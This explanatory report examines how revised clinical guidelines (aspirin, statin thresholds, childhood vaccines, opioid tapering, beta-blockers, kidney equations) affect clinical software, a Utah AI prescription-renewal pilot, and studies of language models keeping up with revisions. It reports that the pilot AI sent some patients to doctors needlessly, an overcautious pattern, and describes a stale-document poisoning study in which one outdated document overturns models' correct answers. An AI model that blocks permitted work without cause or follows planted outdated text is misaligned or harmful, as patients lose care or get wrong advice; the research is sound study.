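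In the trials that the task force pooled for the 2022 advice, low-dose aspirin lowered the odds of a major cardiovascular event by about 10% and raised the odds of a major bleed by about 44%. If those effects lasted for ten years, aspirin would prevent about 9 heart attacks or strokes among 1,000 people with a 10% risk of having one in that time. It would also cause about 9 major bleeds if 2% of them would have had one without aspirin, or about 17 if they were older and 4% would have had one. The 2% and 4% are invented for the example, but the risk of bleeding does rise with age, which is why the advice is now firmer for people in their sixties than for people in their fifties.

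The row for people in their fifties is the hardest to implement in software. Changing "start" to "do not start" takes only a small wording edit, but changing it to "decide individually" means the program has to stop issuing a reminder and instead help with a conversation about bleeding and personal preference. The 2022 advice is also about starting aspirin, so a program can't simply apply it to everyone already taking the drug.

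### PREVENT: a new calculator and new thresholds

Aspirin advice changed because the evidence about aspirin changed. The PREVENT equations instead changed the estimate of a patient's risk, with no new evidence that statins work better or worse. In the clinic records that Wright and colleagues studied, the equations roughly halved the average estimated risk.

Anderson, Wilson and Sussman estimated in 2024 that this would reduce the number of US adults eligible for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke from 45.4 million to 28.3 million if treatment thresholds stayed the same. About 4.1 million of those who would lose eligibility were already taking a statin.

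The 2026 US cholesterol guideline avoided this by lowering the thresholds to 5% and 3%. The table shows the effect on three imaginary patients, assuming that PREVENT reduces each patient's risk estimate by the average proportion. The actual proportion varies from person to person.

| Old estimate | PREVENT estimate | Old 7.5% threshold, old equations | Old 7.5% threshold, PREVENT | 2026 guideline |
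|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.8% | Treat | Don't treat | Treat |
| 8% | 3.8% | Treat | Don't treat | Discuss, then perhaps treat |
| 6.5% | 3.1% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Discuss, then perhaps treat |

The 2026 guideline brings more people into consideration for a statin, but it now firmly recommends one only from a risk of roughly 10% as calculated with the old equations.

American panels revised their blood pressure guidance in 2025, and it now also uses the PREVENT equations to help decide whether to prescribe drugs for people whose pressure is only moderately raised. The threshold is a risk of 7.5%. That risk includes heart failure, whereas the one used for statins covers only heart attack and stroke. A program therefore has to take two different outputs from one calculator and compare each with its own threshold.

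The aspirin rule needs the same care as the statin threshold, because the task force set its 10% threshold with the old equations in mind. A 55-year-old with a risk of 11% on those equations might score about 5% on PREVENT, and the software would no longer suggest discussing aspirin.

### When two countries disagree

In England, NICE advises doctors to offer a statin at a ten-year risk of 10%, twice the American figure for a recommendation. The real gap is smaller because the two risks are calculated differently. English doctors use QRISK3, an equation based on English patients' records, which gives higher percentages because it also counts angina and brief interruptions of the blood supply to the brain.

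Panels often disagree about the same condition even when they cite the same trials, as McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007) note in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?*. They examined 338 recommendations on diabetes, cholesterol and blood pressure from the United States, Canada and Europe. Of these, 231 cited randomised trials, but only 105 of those rested on high-quality evidence. The most common problem was that the trial participants differed from the patients the recommendation covered. Panels then have to judge whether the results apply to those patients, and reasonable panels can reach different conclusions.

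### The split over childhood vaccines

The disagreement over childhood vaccines in the United States is harder to settle, because both authorities are American and address the same children. For decades, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set the national schedule with advice from a committee of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, explains that representatives of paediatricians, family doctors and nurses took part in the committee's reviews, and that its decisions affected which vaccines insurers paid for.

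In January 2026, under the direction of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, lists the six it dropped: those against Covid-19, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus and RSV, a virus that can cause serious lung infections in babies. The CDC still recommended them for children at high risk, and parents of other children could choose them after talking to a doctor.

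A federal judge blocked the change in March because the CDC had not consulted the committee. On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order calling for similar cuts, but legal experts told Mosbergen that such an order can't change the schedule by itself. The federal schedule therefore remained as it was in July 2025. It recommended routine vaccines against 16 diseases and left Covid-19 vaccination of healthy children to families and their doctors.

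The committee that would normally resolve this could not meet, because a judge had also blocked Kennedy's appointments to it. At an appeal hearing on 6 October, a government lawyer asked the court to lift that order so that Kennedy could form a new committee, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that the appeal judges had doubts about the order, and that one could not tell what legal authority it relied on.

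The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors, publishes its own vaccine schedule. Unlike the federal schedule, it recommends Covid-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for information, and that some have started to write their own.

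The government's main argument is that the United States recommends more vaccines than comparable countries. MacKinnon's *Trump spares kids from being Big Pharma's pin cushions* (2026), an article supporting the order in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, quotes the phrase "global outlier". The president also cited autism when he signed the order, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order on childhood vaccination recommendations, citing autism*. Andrew Racine, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that there was "no new evidence to justify significant changes". The academy's *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes its schedule as based on continuing review of the latest data on each vaccine.

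The evidence better supports the academy. Large studies in several countries have found no link between childhood vaccines and autism. The comparison with other countries is a fair reason to ask whether every vaccine is worthwhile, but it can't settle the question because countries differ in disease rates, access to care and budgets. A vaccine that one country leaves out may still do more good than harm in another.

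### A chatbot limited to official sources

A developer might hope to avoid such disputes by using only official sources. On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as doing this. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it was built partly with Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. On the same day, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

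In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong. She points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. When those agencies change a page, the chatbot's source changes, even if the evidence has not.

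Until 2025, few people would have objected to the same design. It would have kept out a lot of bad information, and paediatricians had helped to shape the CDC schedule that a chatbot would have repeated. But the restriction excludes the academy, which isn't a government body. A parent who now asks about Covid-19 vaccination for a one-year-old could get an accurate account of the federal schedule without learning that the country's main society of children's doctors disagrees with it.

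The operator of a chatbot can also decide which questions it answers. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), America.gov at first contradicted some of Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election. It later stopped answering certain political questions but still contradicted other claims. A chatbot restricted to official sources can therefore contradict the officials in charge, perhaps because government archives hold the work of many agencies and earlier administrations. Its behaviour can also change quickly while the website looks the same to users.

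### How a system could choose

Jurisdiction is the natural place to start, and it settles the statin question for most patients. A doctor in Leeds should follow NICE and use QRISK3, and a doctor in Boston should use PREVENT with the American thresholds. A system that compared an English percentage with an American threshold would give advice that neither country's panel supports. But jurisdiction doesn't settle whether a parent should follow the CDC or the academy. It only determines which schedule affects insurance or school entry, and individual US states set the school rules.

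Each document needs a status, such as in force, suspended or withdrawn, as well as a date, and someone has to check that status against court rulings as well as journals. Choosing the most recent document gives the right answer for aspirin but would have failed for vaccines. The January 2026 schedule was newer than the July 2025 one, but after the March ruling the older one applied again. A program that had copied the January schedule and missed the ruling would have left out five vaccines that were routine again for all children. (The sixth, Covid-19, had already stopped being routine for all children.) A newer document from one body also doesn't cancel an older one from another.

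A system could instead prefer the recommendation with the better evidence. This criterion comes closest to what patients need, and it is the only one of these that would rule out a change made for political reasons, but it is also the hardest to apply. McAlister and colleagues showed that a recommendation can cite a trial and still lack good evidence, so the system would have to check whether the trial's participants resembled the patient and whether it measured outcomes that matter. Language models can still fail to follow a revision, and a model that misjudged the evidence could overrule a good panel. The developer would also be taking sides in public disputes, with no committee or public comment to justify its choice.

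Showing both recommendations avoids a hidden choice, but it can make them look equally well supported, and most parents can't judge between them. The display would be more useful if it named each body, gave the date and legal status of its advice, and explained why the recommendations differ. For a healthy one-year-old, the system could report that the academy recommends a Covid-19 vaccine and the federal schedule leaves the decision to the family and doctor. For rotavirus, it could report that the academy and the federal schedule in force both recommend the vaccine, and that the government has tried to change the federal recommendation without new evidence about the vaccine itself.

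Most guideline differences don't need so much explanation. A doctor in Leeds who asks for the statin threshold wants one number, and listing every country's threshold would make it harder to find. A system could reasonably give the current local guideline by default and mention another authority only when its advice would change what the patient does.

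## What happens to patients already treated under the old guideline?

When a panel narrows or withdraws a recommendation, the revision may not apply to the many patients already taking the treatment. The 2022 aspirin advice, for example, is about starting the drug, but someone who has taken it for ten years has to decide whether to stop.

The results of a trial of starting a drug include the side effects that make some people give up in the first weeks. A trial of stopping enrols people who have taken the drug for months or years and mostly tolerate it, and some may have withdrawal symptoms when they stop. Stopping a drug can therefore be risky for patients already taking it, even if starting it does little for new patients.

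A patient's own history is also evidence. If a man's chest pain returned both times he ran out of tablets, he has a reason to keep taking them that no trial average can provide. Software that only compares his current prescriptions with a new threshold doesn't take it into account.

### Opioid doses

In March 2016 the CDC published a guideline for primary care doctors on prescribing opioids for chronic pain outside cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. Overdose deaths had been rising for years, and studies had found that the risk of overdose rose with the prescribed dose. Doctors compare opioids by converting doses to morphine milligram equivalents (MME), so 60 mg of oxycodone counts as 90 MME. The guideline advised doctors to reassess carefully before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and to either avoid raising it to 90 or justify doing so.

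Both thresholds applied to dose increases. For patients already above them, the guideline advised doctors to discuss the risks and offer a gradual taper, which the patient could decline.

Trial evidence supports caution about starting opioids. In 2018, Krebs and colleagues reported a trial of 240 US veterans with chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee. After a year, those who started opioids functioned no better than those who started other painkillers, and their pain was slightly worse. But the trial excluded people already on long-term opioids, so it can't show what happens when they have to stop.

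Legislators and insurers nevertheless turned the thresholds into limits for everyone. A 2016 Maine law capped most prescriptions at 100 MME a day and gave patients on higher doses until July 2017 to comply. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, proposed having pharmacy software block prescriptions at 90 MME from 2019. After objections, it instead required an alert that a pharmacist could clear after consulting the prescriber, and it allowed insurers to add a block at 200 MME. It was harder to program software to account for a doctor's reasons for exceeding 90 MME than to check whether a dose exceeded it.

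Mark and Parish studied 494 people in Vermont's Medicaid programme who stopped high-dose opioids, and found that the median time from high dose to none was one day. Almost half later had an opioid-related emergency visit or hospital stay. That study had no comparison group, but four larger studies compared patients or time periods.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva and colleagues, 2020: 1.4 million veterans | Stopping or continuing opioids | Death rate from overdose or suicide 1.7 times as high after stopping for people treated for up to 30 days, and 6.8 times for those treated for over 400 days |
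| Agnoli and colleagues, 2021: 113,618 insured patients | Tapering or a stable dose | Overdose or withdrawal 9.3 against 5.5 per 100 patients a year; mental-health crises 7.6 against 3.3 |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2022: 19,377 patients who tapered | The same patients before tapering and one to two years after it began | Overdose or withdrawal 1.57 times as frequent afterwards; mental-health crises 1.52 times |
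| Larochelle and colleagues, 2022: 199,836 patients | A stable dose, a taper or an abrupt stop | Overdose or suicide event within 11 months: 0.96%, 1.10% and 1.28% |

None of these studies randomly assigned patients. Doctors often cut a dose because they are worried about misuse, heavy drinking or depression, which make an overdose or a crisis more likely whether or not the dose is cut. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for many differences and found higher risks with faster reductions. Tapering would produce this pattern if it caused the harm, but doctors may also cut fastest when they are most alarmed. The study's first outcome also combines overdose with withdrawal, which is a direct effect of cutting the dose and usually less dangerous.

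Fenton and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing the same patients over time, although their lives may have got worse just before the taper began. Larochelle and colleagues excluded people with signs of opioid misuse and analysed the records as if they came from a trial. The difference in event rates between tapering and a stable dose shrank to 0.15 percentage points, or about one extra event for every 700 people. For abrupt stopping, the margin of error included the possibility of no difference.

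Cutting doses therefore probably harmed some patients, but nobody knows how many. None of the four studies found that the cuts made patients safer overall, which was the purpose of the limits.

Voluntary tapering looks better. In an English trial (Sandhu et al., 2023), 608 people with chronic pain received either group sessions and individual support or a booklet and a relaxation CD. After a year, 29% of the supported group had stopped opioids, compared with 7% of the others, and pain interfered with daily life about equally in both groups. These people had volunteered for a trial about reducing opioids and could go at their own pace, unlike a patient whose pharmacy refuses the prescription.

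In April 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, warned of withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among patients whose opioids had been stopped suddenly or reduced too fast. Later that month, "No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing", a paper by the people who wrote the 2016 guideline, said that policymakers had misapplied it by imposing rigid dose limits and abrupt tapers.

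The CDC's 2022 revision removed the dose thresholds from the recommendations, though the supporting text still discusses them. It also added a recommendation for patients already taking opioids. If the benefits outweigh the risks, the doctor should continue treatment. If they do not, the doctor should work with the patient to taper the dose gradually. Only a life-threatening problem, such as signs of an impending overdose, justifies an abrupt stop. For people who have taken opioids for a year or more, the CDC suggests cutting the dose by no more than 10% a month.

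This recommendation is based on the CDC's lowest grade of evidence, and it could not repeal state laws or change insurers' software. A developer who updates a system for the 2022 guideline has to find every rule that came from the old thresholds, including those that cite an insurer or a statute instead of the CDC.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Doctors have much better evidence about beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Trials from the 1970s and 1980s showed that they saved lives after a heart attack, and guidelines recommended them for almost everyone who had had one. Those trials took place before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries with stents and prescribed statins, so several teams have retested beta-blockers.

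The results depend partly on the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pumps out. A fraction of 50% or more is normal, and 40% or less means the heart is clearly weakened. The new trials left out most people with such hearts, because the case for beta-blockers is strong in that group.

| Trial | Question | Patients | Main outcome with the drug | Without it |
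|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | Start? | 5,020, ejection fraction 50% or more | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| REBOOT, 2025 | Start? | 8,438, above 40% | 22.5 per 1,000 a year | 21.7 per 1,000 a year |
| BETAMI–DANBLOCK, 2025 | Start? | 5,574, 40% or more | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| ABYSS, 2024 | Stop? | 3,698, 40% or more | 21.1% | 23.8% |

The rates aren't comparable across rows because each trial counted different events. REDUCE-AMI counted only deaths and heart attacks, while BETAMI–DANBLOCK also counted strokes, heart failure, dangerous heart rhythms and unplanned procedures on the arteries. Only BETAMI–DANBLOCK found a clear benefit from starting the drug.

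Researchers then pooled patients from several trials and separated them by heart function. Among 17,801 people with a normal ejection fraction, 8.1% of those assigned to a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not assigned to one. Among 1,885 people with an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%, the figures were 10.7% and 14.4%. A larger benefit in this group makes biological sense, because stress hormones put more strain on a weakened heart and beta-blockers counteract them.

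ABYSS tested stopping beta-blockers in French patients who had had a heart attack a median of 2.9 years earlier and had been free of serious heart trouble for at least six months. The trial was designed to show that stopping was at most 3 percentage points worse than continuing, but it did not show this. The estimated difference was 2.8 points, but the margin of error ran from almost zero to 5.5 points. Stopping didn't improve quality of life either.

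Deaths and heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, and the difference came mostly from hospital admissions for heart problems. Blood pressure and heart rate rose in the people who stopped, which could have brought back chest pain. But patients and doctors knew who had stopped, so they may have been quicker to seek or arrange admission in that group.

SMART-DECISION, a South Korean trial of 2,540 people who had taken a beta-blocker for at least a year, reached a different conclusion in 2026. Stopping the drug was non-inferior to continuing it on a combined outcome of death, another heart attack or admission for heart failure. That outcome leaves out admissions for chest pain, so the two trials' results conflict less than they appear to. Stopping probably doesn't raise the risk of death for stable patients with good heart function, but it may send some of them back to hospital.

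A hospital could reasonably program its software to stop recommending a beta-blocker to new patients with a normal ejection fraction. It should not use the same rule to tell existing patients to stop, since some also take the drug for high blood pressure, angina or an irregular heart rhythm. The 2023 American guideline on chronic coronary disease sensibly suggested that doctors review the reason for the drug after a year.

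### Kidney function without race

Applying new opioid thresholds too forcefully to patients already being treated was a mistake, but in kidney transplantation, leaving existing patients alone would have preserved an injustice.

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The 2009 equation usually used in the United States multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so a Black patient's kidneys appeared to work better than those of a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. An equation published in 2021 leaves race out.

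| Patient and creatinine level | 2009 equation, Black | 2009 equation, not Black | 2021 equation, everyone | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 60, 3.5 mg/dL | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 20 or below: waiting time for a transplant can start |
| Man of 70, 2.4 mg/dL | 30.5 | 26.3 | 28.3 | Below 30: do not take metformin |

In the United States, a patient's place in the queue for a deceased-donor kidney depends partly on waiting time, which can start when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or when dialysis begins. Under the old equation, a 60-year-old Black man with the creatinine level in the table had to wait until his kidneys got worse before he could join the queue, while a white man with the same result could already join.

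The national transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based equations in 2022, but changing the equation for future blood tests would not have restored the waiting time the Black patient had already lost. From January 2023, the network therefore also required hospitals to look for Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier. Hospitals had a year to find the old laboratory results and apply for a correction. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained credit for an average of about two more years of waiting, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

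The correction depended on old blood tests, so patients whose early results were missing could be harder to help. It didn't deduct waiting time from anyone else, but moving some people up a queue delays others.

The same recalculation needs more care when it affects treatment. For the 70-year-old in the table, the estimate falls from 30.5 to 28.3, crossing the limit for metformin, a diabetes drug, although his kidneys have not changed. The new figure is a good reason to review the drug. But if the software plots the old and new estimates on one line, the doctor may think his kidneys are failing. The software should recalculate the earlier results with the 2021 equation before checking for a trend.

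### Renewing prescriptions automatically

All these patients have to renew their prescriptions, and each renewal is a chance to ask whether the drug still makes sense. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles some renewals. For the pilot, the state waived its rules against prescribing without a licence.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists about 190 drugs, including statins, aspirin, antidepressants, acid-suppressing drugs and seven beta-blockers. It excludes controlled substances, including opioids. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a treatment plan.

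The patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. The system then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. A doctor takes over if the information conflicts, the case is complicated or the drug may be causing a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

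Under the agreement, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after it takes effect. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who renew without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

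Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The doctor wanted more information about the rest, roughly 65 of every 1,000 requests. A second doctor looked at such cases and usually thought renewal was appropriate. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

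The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors' review could also miss outdated treatment, because they judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If neither the patient nor the dispensing record indicated that a specialist had stopped the drug, the AI and the doctor could both wrongly judge renewal appropriate.

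In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged that a hospital or specialist may have stopped a drug that still looks active in the dispensing data. It nevertheless advised against requiring access to patients' full medical records, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and would have to record why any patient declined.

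The concern about access is fair, and the memorandum is right that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little review. Its claim that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most is less convincing, because the list includes metformin and furosemide, and the memorandum itself mentions that metformin decisions depend on kidney tests.

The system's question about a drug's purpose would catch some cases where the reason for the drug has lapsed, such as a patient who takes an acid-suppressing drug for a stomach infection that has cleared up. A beta-blocker is harder to catch. Suppose a woman with a normal ejection fraction takes metoprolol only because she had a heart attack three years ago. She would truthfully give the heart attack as her reason, and the agreement lists "cardiovascular disease and prevention" among the drug's uses. To question the renewal,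 the system would need her heart scan and the recent trials.

The system could also miss a prescribing cascade. Diltiazem and furosemide are both on Utah's list, so the 87-year-old whose diltiazem made her ankles swell could have renewed both. Each drug would have a plausible purpose if the system considered it separately. The system does review all of a patient's medicines for harmful interactions, but it would discover that the furosemide was treating a side effect of the diltiazem only if it asked when the swelling began.

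The formal triggers for human review mostly concern danger. In a separate Utah pilot, the company Legion renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy and severe side effects among the reasons to bring in a clinician. A patient who has been well for years and may no longer need the drug would not meet any of these criteria.

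Refusing to renew a prescription can be unsafe. If the woman on metoprolol has three tablets left, a refusal could make her stop a beta-blocker suddenly, which no trial supports. Doctronic also hopes to make fewer unnecessary referrals. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would save patients trouble but give doctors fewer opportunities to ask whether a patient still needs the drug.

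The May memorandum proposes a better approach, but only for a few drugs. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, would get a first renewal of 30 days. At a visit around day 90, a doctor would check their kidneys and assess whether they still needed the drug, and doctors would then review the prescription twice a year. Under a similar schedule for beta-blockers, the woman could keep taking metoprolol until a doctor had seen her heart scan, discussed the trials with her and, if she wanted to stop, planned a taper.

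## Do AI systems keep up when a guideline is revised?

An AI system that renews prescriptions can question an outdated beta-blocker only if it applies advice issued after the drug was prescribed. Researchers have tested how language models handle revised advice, both from memory and when given the new text. Prediction models go out of date differently. A new guideline can make an accurate model look wrong, and retraining the model can then deprive patients of treatment.

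### Answers from memory

Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, updates many of them as new evidence appears. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, on 512 questions where the reviewers' conclusion had changed. In 2011, for example, reviewers had too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little. The models had to answer from memory whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient.

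The share of outdated answers ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3. However, a model guessing at random among the three possible answers would pick the outdated one a third of the time, and the models' scores on the latest conclusions were close to guessing. The most common change was from "not enough evidence" to a definite answer, so an outdated reply was often too cautious rather than dangerous. The models' explanations are stronger evidence that they relied on old research, because they often cited reviews that were many years old. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before.

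In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used successive editions of real guidelines to build TempoMed-Bench, a test of 721 multiple-choice questions about what changed between editions. Each question has five options: one matches the current guideline, one matches the earlier edition, two are plausible but match neither, and the last is "I don't know".

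GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the superseded one 15.1%, and one of the two made-up alternatives 2.9%. It had evidently learned the old advice, because it picked the superseded answer five times as often as the two made-up ones combined. If it had been guessing when it went wrong, it would have picked the made-up ones about twice as often as the superseded one.

The older GPT-4o chose the current answer only 45.0% of the time, but it chose the outdated one less often (7.6%) because it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. A doctor who gets that reply will probably look up the guideline, but one who gets outdated advice stated confidently may not.

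Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. That date is therefore a poor indicator of which guidelines a model has learned. The model may have learned little or nothing about a guideline published two years earlier.

The models were even worse at identifying when advice was in force. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier edition had recommended, the models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on current editions. The researchers also took guidelines with exactly two editions and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement agreed with the guideline then in force. GPT-5's answers switched at the right year in 3.6% of cases and changed back and forth with no sensible pattern in 78%. A hospital checking whether a past prescription followed the guideline of its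 day should consult the old edition instead of a model.

### Answers with the new text supplied

A model that is given the new guideline should not need to rely on memory. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 revisions drawn from 308 guideline updates. They gave each model the clinical topic, the old recommendation with its year, and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, then asked it to write the updated recommendation.

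GPT-5 marked each answer on three measures. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model (the one the researchers studied most closely), a larger open model, and the best of the 14 models.

| Measure | What the answer had to do | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Reflect the direction or meaning of the change | 90.8% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Clinical correctness | Agree with the current recommendation in clinical terms | 80.2% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
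| Full incorporation | Include every clinically important part of the change | 58.5% | 59.6% | 77.9% |

An AI system's answer can reflect a guideline change without fully incorporating the new advice. For example, a model might write that, under the 2022 aspirin advice, people in their fifties should now decide individually whether to start aspirin. That answer omits the condition that the person's ten-year risk must be at least 10%.

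GPT-5.6 Sol almost always recognised the change, yet about one in twelve of its answers was clinically wrong even though the new evidence was in the prompt. In most families, bigger models did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly narrowed. Full incorporation was less than 5 points higher in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 than in the 4-billion version. MedGemma 27B, which has medical training, still reached only 60.4%.

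Most incomplete answers left out part of the new advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers wrongly kept clinically important old content, but the rate was much higher for some kinds of revision.

| Kind of revision | Answers that kept outdated content |
|---|---|
| Change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation | 10.7% |
| Extension to more patients | 10.6% |
| Restriction to fewer patients | 9.2% |
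| Entirely new recommendation | 3.0% |

Models also kept old content more often when a procedure changed than when a recommendation was new, after the researchers adjusted for text length and the years between editions. In all these cases, much of the old wording is still valid, and the model has to change one part of it. The aspirin revision for people in their fifties changed the strength of the recommendation from "start" to "decide individually". A model that keeps the old strength recommends aspirin when the panel now leaves that choice to the patient.

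When a panel replaced one recommendation with another, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. Its rate of full incorporation was highest for withdrawn recommendations, at 72.0%, but the differences in this rate across the 12 kinds of revision could be due to chance.

An answer can leave out part of a revised guideline and still be clinically acceptable. Two doctors checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, including extra examples of some difficult kinds of revision. They judged that 156 fully incorporated the new advice, 83 were incomplete but acceptable, and 61 were clinically incorrect. Omitting a detail about routine follow-up may do no harm, but omitting a restriction on who should take a drug could harm a patient.

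Zeng and colleagues' test may exaggerate omissions because it asked for a concise recommendation. The models were less likely to incorporate long recommendations in full, so they may have left out some details to keep their answers short. GPT-5 also extracted the revisions, verified them and marked the answers. In the sample that the doctors marked too, it found full incorporation slightly more often than they did (57.3% against 52.0%). A second model marked all of Qwen3-4B's answers and found nearly the same gap. The doctors were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, who judged revisions well outside their specialties.

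In other respects ChronoEvo is easier than clinical practice, because someone had already picked out only the right evidence. Bergamaschi and colleagues instead gave models a whole topic from BMJ Best Practice. Their 630 cases cover changes that its editors made between December 2025 and September 2026. Without the revised text, seven Gemini models matched the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Supplying the text raised this by 15.0 percentage points, but about one answer in seven still didn't match.

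### Why old advice persists

Older guidance has had more time to spread, so it can appear more often in a model's training text. OLMo 2's training text is public, which let Vladika and colleagues count how often the title of each Cochrane review appears in it. The counts fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest. Similarly, a guideline from 2012 has years of articles and web pages that quote it, while its replacement may have a few months' worth. This imbalance would explain the gradual decline in TempoMed-Bench, although neither team tested the explanation by training one model on different proportions of old and new text.

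The training text also contains more American medicine than any other kind, which may be why the Gemini models did worse outside the United States. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of cases on which American and international guidance differ, and the models scored 11.1 points lower on the international versions. They sometimes used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, while applying American thresholds. Giving them the right regional edition cut the gap to 5.4 points. A doctor in Leeds who asks about statins therefore needs to check the threshold even if the answer mentions the NHS.

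*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes conflicts within a model's training data from conflicts between its training and the text it receives. A model that has learned two editions of a guideline may agree with whichever one the user mentions. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o endorsed current recommendations 90% of the time but rejected contradictory, supposedly outdated ones only 39.5% of the time. This suggests that a model's agreement with a plausible treatment is poor evidence that the treatment is current. However, the researchers invented the outdated versions, so the result doesn't measure memory of real guidelines.

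Studies differ on how often models follow text that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models still gave the answer they had learned 47% of the time. In the other, the contradictory passage was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the passage.

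Models will probably follow a clinical guideline even when it is out of date, because it is fluent and authoritative. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) added one outdated document to questions that models had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.5 then got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Without an instruction to trust the document, a superseded guideline overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers and 30% of a Llama model's. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Developers often include such an instruction to stop a model from relying on old training. It works well with a current document, which open models followed in at least 97% of trials, but with a superseded one it causes models to give up more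 correct answers.

Bergamaschi and colleagues found that all seven Gemini models did worse with the superseded edition of a guideline in the prompt than with no guideline at all. A hospital that leaves old editions in the library its AI searches could therefore get worse advice than if it had no library.

### Do the remedies work?

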